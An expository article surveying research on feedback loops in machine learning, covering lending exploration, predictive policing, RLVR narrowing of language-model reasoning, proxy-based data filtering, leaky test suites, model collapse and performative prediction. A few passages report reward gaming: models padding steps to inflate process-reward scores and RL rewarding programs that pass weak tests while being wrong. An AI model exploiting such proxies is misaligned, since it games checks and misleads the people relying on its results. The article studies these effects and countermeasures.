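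With $\rho=0.5$, the bonus after 20 loans is 0.11. This raises the town's score from 75% to 86%, so the lender continues. If the true rate is 85%, further loans will probably correct the estimate. If the true rate is 75%, the bonus shrinks to 0.05 after 100 loans and the lender stops, after about 80 extra loans. In the full algorithm, $\rho$ rises slowly over time, which can give a rejected group another chance.

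A simpler remedy is to approve everybody for a trial period and then keep the rule fixed. But under the guarantees Jiang and colleagues prove, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with a trial period and about 100 times as many with the bonus. These guarantees assume the learner's model has the right mathematical form.

### Patrols find crime where they look

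The lender's mistake begins with bad luck. A predictive policing system uses records of past crimes to decide where to send officers, and it can go wrong even if every record is accurate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a system as an urn of coloured balls.

Each ball in an urn stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows whether the crime happened in area A or B. Every day, an officer draws a ball, visits the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. This is a feedback loop, because the system's outputs affect the data it trains on next.

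Suppose a visit finds a crime with probability 0.10 in A and 0.12 in B. Area B then has $0.12/0.22=54.5\%$ of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues want it to receive the same share of patrols. But if a share $x$ of patrols goes to B, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is

$$\frac{0.12x}{0.12x+0.10(1-x)}.$$

With patrols split equally, this gives the correct 54.5%. But once 54.5% of patrols go to B, it supplies 59.0% of new records. B's share of new records keeps exceeding its share of patrols until the latter reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to the area with more crime, however small the difference.

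The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. If the police set each month's patrols using only the previous month's records, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A would grow by a factor of 1.2 every month, and B would have about 90% of them after a year. An urn that keeps every record changes more slowly. If it starts with ten balls of each colour and follows its average path, B has 61% of the balls after about 240 new records and only 72% after about 3,500.

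If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols between them settles at a random value that depends on the earliest records. If each area starts with one record, every split is equally likely, so the system cannot learn that the crime rates are the same.

Whether concentrating patrols on B is a failure depends on the objective. An officer who always visits B finds 0.12 crimes per visit, compared with 0.11 when patrols match the true shares, so always visiting B maximises discovered crimes. But it fails the intended objective of matching patrols to crime, and the resulting records mislead anyone who uses them to estimate where crime happens.

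### Correcting for how often officers visit

Ensign and colleagues correct the records by discarding a larger share of them from the area that officers visit more. If 90% of patrols go to B, the system discards 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in A. In 1,000 visits, officers go to B 900 times and find 108 crimes on average, of which the system keeps 10.8. They go to A 100 times and find 10 on average, of which it keeps 9. Area B's share of the remaining records is $10.8/19.8=54.5\%$, which is correct.

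The same thing happens for any split. If B's share of patrols is $x$, the system keeps B's crimes at a rate of $0.12x(1-x)$ and A's at a rate of $0.10(1-x)x$. The factor $x(1-x)$ cancels when we compare them, so filtering the training data removes a bias here. Another method is to keep all the records and divide each area's count by its share of visits, which gives $108/0.9=120$ for B and $10/0.1=100$ for A. Survey statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Neither method helps with an area that officers never visit, because it has no records to discard or reweight.

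Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols. In the urn model, it ended up with all of them without the correction, but its share settled near 56.7% with it. They also applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing system, whose predictions remained noisy but then fluctuated around the right ratio.

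Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer visits. In the example with rates of 0.10 and 0.12, giving reports and officers' discoveries equal weight lowers B's long-run share from 100% to about 57%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, the share is about 71%. So reports limit the runaway effect, but to remove it, the system must discount only the officers' discoveries and count residents' reports from both areas in full.

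This assumes that residents and officers both record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in one area distrust the police and report less, their reports will undercount crime there, and the correction for visits cannot fix that error.

### Answers that a model never produces

A language model trained with RLVR has the lender's problem with a very large number of options. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derived how much an average training step changes the logit of an option $v$, which is the score the network turns into a probability. We can write their result as

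$$\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[\hat A(v)-\sum_u\pi(u)\hat A(u)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(v)$ is the option's current probability and $\hat A$ is its advantage. Because of the factor $\pi(v)$, a correct answer with a probability of 0.01% gets a thousandth of the push of an equally good answer with a probability of 10%. Even this small push is an average over many steps. If the model makes 16 attempts at a question, the rarer answer has a 0.16% chance of appearing at all.

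*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applying both in that order turns 40271 into 02714 and then 32714. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw them combined. None of the models solved any of 150 combined problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

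After 150 updates with GRPO, two of the models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48%. Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce. The other models needed help to start, and Qu gave Qwen3-1.7B that help by first training it on 100 worked examples of combined problems. The model then solved 6% before reinforcement learning and 45% afterward.

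### Questions gained and lost

Researchers often ask whether RLVR changes a model's support, meaning the set of outputs it has a non-zero chance of producing. Strictly, it hardly can, because these networks give almost any text some tiny probability. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether each model passed the check at least once in many attempts at each question, between 1,024 and 16,384 for most comparisons. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model, from which training started, solved it.

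| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but training greatly improved accuracy on a single attempt. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, and both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. Wu and colleagues report these single-attempt results for "ProRL", and they mainly study the first version.

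The losses are unlikely to be sampling noise, which would produce about as many gains as losses if the models' abilities had not changed. But there were also more questions to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. After training, the model no longer solved 7% of those, and it solved 6% of the questions the base model could not.

The base model may have solved some of the lost questions by lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues note that a right answer reached by bad reasoning may pass the checks. On AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer within 8,192 attempts. The base model was not guessing at random, since it solved only 93.3% of the 2024 problems, against 83.3% for ProRL. But training made final answers less varied, which would also have reduced the number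 of lucky guesses.

Another comparison suggests that further training does not always cause narrowing. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, either with a variant of GRPO or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. On one test, the GRPO model scored higher than the fine-tuned model with a single attempt (41% against 36%). With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 67%, the base model 63% and the GRPO model 55%. Worked solutions can show the model methods it would rarely try by itself.

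### How the narrowing feeds itself

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called recursive space contraction. Suppose a model can answer a question using a familiar correct method (A), a rare correct method (B) or a wrong method (C). The table shows one training step, large enough to make the effect visible.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
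| Before the step | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| After rewarding A | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| After penalising C | 82% | 4% | 14% |

Rewarding A makes B less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. Penalising C also makes B less likely, because it raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's logit rises by 0.6 and B's by only 0.05. Only rewarding B would make it more likely, and the model uses B in just 5% of attempts. Averaged over all three cases, B's probability falls, so the model tries B less often and there are even fewer chances to reward it.

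Losing B does no harm on this question, since A also works, but it matters if another question needs B. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this kind of interference between questions. As training continued, models became less likely to produce correct solutions that the base model had found for other problems. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but coverage, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Nguyen and colleagues improved coverage by training only on problems that the model seldom solved and penalising it for losing its earlier behaviour.

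Wang and colleagues instead changed what happens after an error. Their method lowers the probability of the word or word fragment the model chose and raises the combined probability of the other options among the base model's eight most likely. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests. "Many attempts" means 256 on three of the tests and 16 on the other two.

| Model | Attempts | Base | GRPO | Anchored |
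|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One | 27.7% | 48.7% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Many | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One | 18.8% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Many | 55.1% | 43.8% | 47.1% |

GRPO greatly reduced the range of problems that Llama could solve, and the remedy recovered less than a third of the loss. Qwen lost almost none of its range. Wang and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call the contraction irreversible, because rare methods keep some probability. The experiments also compare ways of training from the start and don't test whether a model that has already narrowed can recover.

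### Can longer training widen the range?

Yao and colleagues argue that RLVR can first narrow what a model solves and later widen it. In an early exploitation stage, the model strengthens good answers it already produces often and rarely tries a better one. Once the familiar answer is close to certain, its probability has little room to grow. In the later exploration stage, the model may happen to produce a better answer. That answer then gets a positive advantage, and the familiar one counts as worse than average.

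Suppose a familiar method is right 70% of the time and a rare method 90% of the time. By their formula, the rare method becomes more likely to be used on average, but the time it needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. A method that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts takes about ten times as long as one it uses once in 1,000. Longer training can therefore work, as it did in the puzzle experiment, but it may take impractically long if the method is rare enough. The rare method must also earn more reward. If it is only equally good, like method B, training has no tendency to bring it back.

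Yao and colleagues suggest training only on attempts that did worse than average, and report that this improved accuracy while largely preserving variety. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who consider such updates part of the problem. They can both be right, because the effect depends on whether the penalised answer is the dominant one. In the earlier example, penalising a wrong answer that had a probability of 35% lowered B from 5% to 4%, because the dominant answer gained the most. If the wrong answer is instead the dominant one, with a probability of 90%, a step of the same size raises an alternative from 5% to 5.7%.

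Longer training does not reliably lead to the second stage. When Wu and colleagues followed one model through 300 steps, its coverage rose temporarily on two tests, then ended lower than it started on both. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, relative to the start. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### Results from late 2026

Recent studies mostly support the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from. The trained models improved mostly by finishing more answers within the length limit or by being right more often when they finished. Problems that the base model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only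 the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these held up when resampled or read. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training could either raise or lower coverage. Most often, it raised accuracy with one attempt and lowered coverage with 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, training one Qwen model on mathematics raised its coverage from 34% to 51%. The training data mattered too, since adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

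Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after training on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model never used it. They propose that training strengthens a strategy on questions where it already works, and that the model then favors it on similar questions. If so, a model can learn to solve a question on which it has never received a reward, as long as it sometimes succeeds on related ones.

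Gains measured over only a few attempts are harder to interpret. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, first by fine-tuning them on 19,492 worked samples and then by reinforcement learning on thousands of new problems. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that each model solved within four attempts, but four attempts are too few to show whether the models could solve a wider range of problems or had only become more reliable at those they could already solve.

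Other methods may keep more of the base model's range. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's parameters and favour those that score well, give broader coverage than GRPO. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write most of each answer but used the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Because the method runs both models at every step, Zhang and colleagues use it to study where the gain comes from, not as a practical way to generate answers.

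## What happens when the proxy decides which training examples are kept?

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from answers it produces. Engineers often discard some of those answers from the training data, usually by a rule that depends on the proxy objective, such as whether an answer passes an automatic check. The proxy then determines which examples can change the model.

### Three common filters

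The simplest filter keeps only answers that pass a check. In rejection sampling, the model answers each question several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains to imitate the rest. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) reports that this method often comes close to stronger kinds of reinforcement learning. The filter discards a failed attempt even if its only mistake is in the last line.

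Another filter drops questions on which every attempt gets the same score. Such questions contribute nothing to GRPO training, so dropping them saves computation. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an established technique.

A similar rule can discard more examples when it is applied before training starts. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each question from the model they were about to train, and kept the question only if between 1 and 15 of them were right. A model that gets a question right 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so the rule removes many questions that the model might have learned to solve.

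Engineers can also remove responses whose reasoning looks poor, even if the final answer is right. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model had to find one counterfeit among four coins, which should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, in as few weighings as possible. The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. These would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the rest of its argument made no sense, but it still gave the correct answer of two weighings, which earns full marks under an outcome reward.

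### What a filter misses

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a filter passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 45 right and 15 wrong, so 75% of what it keeps is right. The other 25% are errors the filter missed, and the model trains on them as if they were correct. On harder questions, where only 10% of answers are right, the same filter keeps 9 right answers and 27 wrong ones.

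The effect of filtering again depends on whether the filter's mistakes are random. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the kept answers exactly, and we filter its outputs again. If the filter makes new random mistakes each time, the share of kept answers that are right rises from 75% to 90%, then to 96% after another round. But if it always makes the same decision about the same answer, everything passes the second time, so accuracy stays at 75% while the pass rate rises from 60% to 100%.

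### Filtering by the quality of the reasoning

Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had another model, Claude, check them for flaws. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the correct answers. To filter out such answers, they used a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of an argument.

A method called PROF ranks right and wrong answers separately by their average step score. It keeps the right answers with the highest averages. Among the wrong answers, it keeps either those with the lowest averages or a random selection. It also tries to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For example, if 12 of 16 attempts are right and PROF keeps 8, it keeps the 4 right answers with the highest averages and all 4 wrong ones.

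Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. By these figures, the flawed share of the remaining right answers falls from 26% to about 18%, and the filter also discards about 44% of the sound ones. Ye and colleagues warn that the filter could remove valid but unusual solutions if the process reward model is biased towards certain kinds of reasoning.

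PROF still improved accuracy. The table compares its average scores on five mathematics tests with those from ordinary GRPO and from adding the step scores to the reward.

| Model | GRPO | Step scores added to reward | PROF, wrong answers kept at random | PROF, wrong answers ranked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
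| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Every model performed worse when the step scores were added to the reward than it did with ordinary GRPO. These models wrote long, repetitive steps that raised the average score. PROF uses the step scores only to choose which attempts the model trains on, so well-scored steps cannot earn a reward for a wrong answer. This makes the scores harder to exploit, although selection still favours whatever raises them.

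Random filtering did only slightly better than GRPO, so most of the gain came from which answers PROF kept. The reasoning improved too. Ye and colleagues took test questions that the 7B model answered correctly after either kind of training, and generated eight new endings from each step of its answers. Endings that started from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often, by 9.2% to 37.4% depending on the test. Claude found flaws in 8% of GRPO's right answers on the test questions and 6% of PROF's. The earlier figure was 26%, so ordinary outcome training may have removed much of the flawed reasoning by itself, although the questions behind that figure may not be comparable.

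### When discarding examples doesn't help

Filtering may do little if the reward favours the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues studied a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model for its own certainty and so needs no correct answers. It measures certainty by how far the model's predictions of the next word or word fragment are from giving every option the same probability.

With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on validation questions fell from 73.43% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54. In one answer listing the divisors of 284, a model trained this way worked out that 284/2 = 142 and then checked its list repeatedly, but never included 142.

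Lu and colleagues tried discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers at random. Accuracy still peaked at about 73%, then fell to 0%, 3.12% and 15.14% respectively. Random filtering gives the model fewer examples but doesn't change which answers the reward favours. Discarding 40% may only have slowed the collapse.

Their own method, SIF, changes both the reward and the filter. It sorts the certainty values within each answer from highest to lowest, then compares answers at ten places in this ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten places. An answer earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others. SIF also excludes short answers and skips groups in which every answer earns the same reward.

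In a separate comparison where the decline was milder, SIF's accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%, while Intuitor's peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. When Intuitor was combined with a random filter that discarded as many answers as SIF did, its accuracy peaked at 67.6% and ended at 61.8%. Excluding short answers while keeping Intuitor's reward raised the final accuracy slightly, to 65.2%. Near the end of another run, the answers SIF kept were only about 2 percentage points more accurate than the full set. This suggests that most of SIF's advantage came from its new reward.

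Choosing suitable questions does not solve the problem either. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested, even though all their training questions had passed the 1-to-15 filter.

### A test suite that passes wrong programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens when an automatic check repeatedly accepts the same mistakes. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short programming problems with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extra tests in the other. The two sets were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps.

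A false pass is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. During training, models rewarded by the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the others. But on 292 new problems, all scored with the extra tests, they were 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

So most of the additional reward came from an easier check, which had little measurable effect on ability. However, both sets of models improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the new problems, so a difference of 0.75 would be a substantial part of their gain.

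Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes and confirmed that 47.57% contained wrong code. Many of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, unsuitable inputs or time limits.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent errors, these outputs made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false passes as of the trained models'. The proportion of rewarded programs that were false passes also stayed about the same throughout training.

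GRPO gives equal credit to every program that passes, so it doesn't favour a wrong program over a right one when both pass. It can still reinforce errors when no right program passes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass. Even so, Zhang found no sign that the models were converging on particular wrong programs. On the problem with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

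Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth in false passes, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them. Larger models and longer tasks could behave differently. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which deliberately systematic errors made training stall or collapse, depending on their pattern.

The effect of wrong reference answers also depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models got worse results once half were wrong.

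Engineers can find many of these weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. Problems with more false passes in this sample also tended to have more during training (rank correlation 0.80). On problems this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others.

### Training new models on old outputs

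Companies also use the outputs of one model to train the next. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety that can result when this happens repeatedly. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data in round $t$ as

$$D_t=(1-\lambda_t)D_0+\lambda_t p_t,$$

where $D_0$ is data from people, $p_t$ is the current model's output, and $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from the model.

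Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of a model's pictures show a rare bird, and the next model trains on 100 of these pictures. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows the bird. If so, the new model never learns to draw it, and neither do the models trained on its pictures. But if 20 of the 100 pictures in each round are fresh photographs, and 1% of photographs show the bird, the bird has an 18% chance of returning in each round.

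Xie and Hu say that collapse is inevitable without real data and is generally considered irreversible. "Irreversible" seems too strong if the original data still exist, because engineers can train on them again. Xie and Hu also report that adding real data to the training set in each round, instead of replacing it, can reduce the problem.

People often choose which outputs to reuse, for example by sharing the pictures they like. Suppose 10% of a model's pictures show aeroplanes, and users are twice as likely to pick a picture of an aeroplane as any other picture. If each new model trains only on the pictures they pick, the ratio of aeroplanes to other pictures doubles every round. Aeroplanes make up 78% of the pictures after five rounds and 99% after ten.

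Fresh data limits this. If half of the training pictures are real, and 10% of those show aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the training data settles at 25%. At that point, 40% of users' picks show aeroplanes, and averaging this with the 10% in the real data gives 25% again. If 90% of the training pictures are real, the share settles at about 11%.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures. They used a formula to simulate users whose preferences drifted towards whatever the model produced. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and the model trained only on the selected pictures, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial preference was for cats, the output became mostly cats instead. When 90% of each round's training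 data were real pictures, all ten classes stayed near their original shares.

The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes, out of ten, to keep at least 8% of the output. All four fell below 8% when half of the training data were real and the real data were spread evenly across the classes. All four stayed above 8% when only a third of the training data were real but they chose the mix of classes in the real data to protect those four.

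### When human curation backfires

If a model trains alone, more human selection should make its outputs closer to what people prefer, though possibly less varied. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) showed that more selection can fail to bring outputs closer to those preferences when models train on each other's outputs.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two models to generate CIFAR-10 pictures. A formula again replaced the users, favouring warm colours for the first model and cool colours for the second. At first, each model's training data were half real pictures and half selected ones. They then added more selected pictures to the first model's data, raising their share to 60%.

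This made the first model's pictures warmer when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the second model. When the share was larger, the additional pictures made the first model's output less warm. Adding more selected data did not necessarily help, because some of it came from a model trained towards the opposite preference.

Curation can also backfire when the selected pictures are the right ones. Suppose that users' choices directly raise the first model's warmth by 1 unit but lower its brightness by 2. The second model learns from these darker pictures, and for each unit of lost brightness it returns pictures that lower the first model's warmth by 0.8. This indirect effect lowers warmth by 1.6 units, so the first model ends up 0.6 units less warm.

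Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind of reversal, but repeated retraining with their numbers would move the models away from the balance point they analyse. Their simulation with 24 features is better evidence. When its two models influenced each other strongly, adding curated data to one lowered the other's score, even though the data's direct effect was to raise that score.

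## Do feedback loops between a model and its data always make errors grow?

Errors don't always grow when a model retrains on data it has influenced. Some feedback loops double an error every round and others remove it, depending on how strongly the model affects the data, whether any inputs disappear, and what the training procedure rewards.

### When predictions change the data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) studied models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation app reports that a road is clear and sends enough drivers there to jam it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that this isn't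 just Goodhart's law, because none of the drivers is trying to manipulate the app.

Deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The model is performatively stable if no other model has lower loss on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, so retraining on data from that distribution gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower loss when each is tested on the data its own deployment produces.

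Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, but the same numbers work for videos. Suppose that, without a platform's influence, viewers would finish 60% of one kind of video and 40% of another, equally common kind. The platform predicts $50\%+\theta$ for the first kind and $50\%-\theta$ for the second. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises the first rate by $0.2\theta$ and lowers the second by the same amount. Retraining gives

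$$\theta_{\text{next}}=0.1+0.2\,\theta.$$

Starting from 0, $\theta$ goes to 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, and settles at 0.125. This model is stable because it correctly predicts that viewers will finish 62.5% of the first kind.

The optimal model has a $\theta$ of about 0.167. It predicts 66.7% for the first kind when the real rate is 63.3%, so its predictions are too extreme. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.2333 compared with 0.2344, because the extra prominence makes viewers more predictable. Retraining won't find this model because its error on the data that the stable model produces is 0.2361, which is higher than the stable model's.

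Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways to get a low loss: learning, which fits the data as they are, and steering, which moves the data to where they are easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never give a reason to change it.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every retraining makes the deployed model worse. In a version with simple numbers, the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2-\theta z$, and deploying $\theta$ produces the data point $z=0.75\,\theta$. The best model for the latest data is $\theta=z$, so each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 and moves it closer to 0. But the loss after deployment is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0, so the learner converges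 to the worst model.

### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature in any direction. After each retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times what it was before. If this ratio is 0.5, the distance after ten rounds is at most about a thousandth of the original.

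If the condition fails, there may be no stable model for retraining to converge to. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. Such sudden jumps are realistic because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Even where a stable model exists, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1.

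Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. In the alternating example, it could predict 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The outcomes would then be 1 and 0 equally often, and the average squared error would be 0.255. The best fixed prediction for those outcomes is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so switching to it would barely reduce the error. They prove that many standard learning algorithms, including gradient descent on a convex loss, produce a sequence of models that is stable in this sense, no matter how people respond to the predictions.

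A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of models the learner must deploy to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. This could be practical for a credit score with twenty parameters, but not for a large neural network, which has far more parameters and a loss that isn't convex.

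### How a weak signal can win

The original condition covers only weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that retraining can also converge when the model affects outcomes far more than anything else does. Suppose that, after a platform deploys the prediction $f$, the average outcome for an input $x$ is

$$a f^*(x)+b f(x).$$

The stable signal $f^*$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the signal and the prediction. In Hardt's example, the outcome is watch time and the stable signal might be a video's quality. The prediction affects watch time because the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch for longer.

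The platform retrains by choosing a new prediction $p$ for each input to minimise the average of

$$(p-y)^2+d\,p^2,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $d\ge0$ sets a penalty on large predictions. If the average outcome is $\bar y$, setting the derivative to zero gives $(p-\bar y)+dp=0$, and so $p=\bar y/(1+d)$. Substituting the average outcome from above,

$$f_{\text{next}}=\frac{a f^*+b f}{1+d}.$$

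Retraining stops changing the prediction when $f_{\text{next}}=f$, which happens at

$$\hat f=\frac{a}{1+d-b}\,f^*.$$

Subtracting $\hat f$ from both sides of the update gives

$$f_{\text{next}}-\hat f=\frac{b}{1+d}\,(f-\hat f).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the error by $b/(1+d)$, so the error shrinks toward zero if $|b|<1+d$. The condition uses the absolute value because $b$ is negative when predictions are self-defeating, as with the navigation app.

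Let $a=0.1$ and $b=2$, so the prediction has 20 times the weight of the signal. The error doubles each round with no penalty and halves with $d=3$. The table shows results for a good video with a signal of 10 and a poor one with a signal of 2. The platform initially ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 1 minute for the good video and 3 for the poor one.

| Round | Good video, $d=0$ | Poor video, $d=0$ | Good video, $d=3$ | Poor video, $d=3$ |
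|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.2 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 7 | 12.6 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 15 | 25.4 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Long run | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Without the penalty, the poor video's lead grows from 2 minutes to 10.4 minutes, but with the penalty, the good video is ahead by the third round and stays ahead.

The platform ranks the videos correctly, but its predictions are too low. In the long run it predicts 0.5 minutes for the good video, while people watch it for an average of $0.1\times10+2\times0.5=2$ minutes. The penalty keeps every prediction at a quarter of the real average.

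Engineers can work out the signal without waiting for convergence. With $d=3$, the good video's prediction goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.625. Each change is half the previous one, so $b/(1+d)=0.5$ and $b=2$. The signal's contribution is $4\times0.75-2\times1=1$ minute, which is correct. The calculation works even when the predictions are growing, as long as the signal and the model's influence stay the same between rounds.

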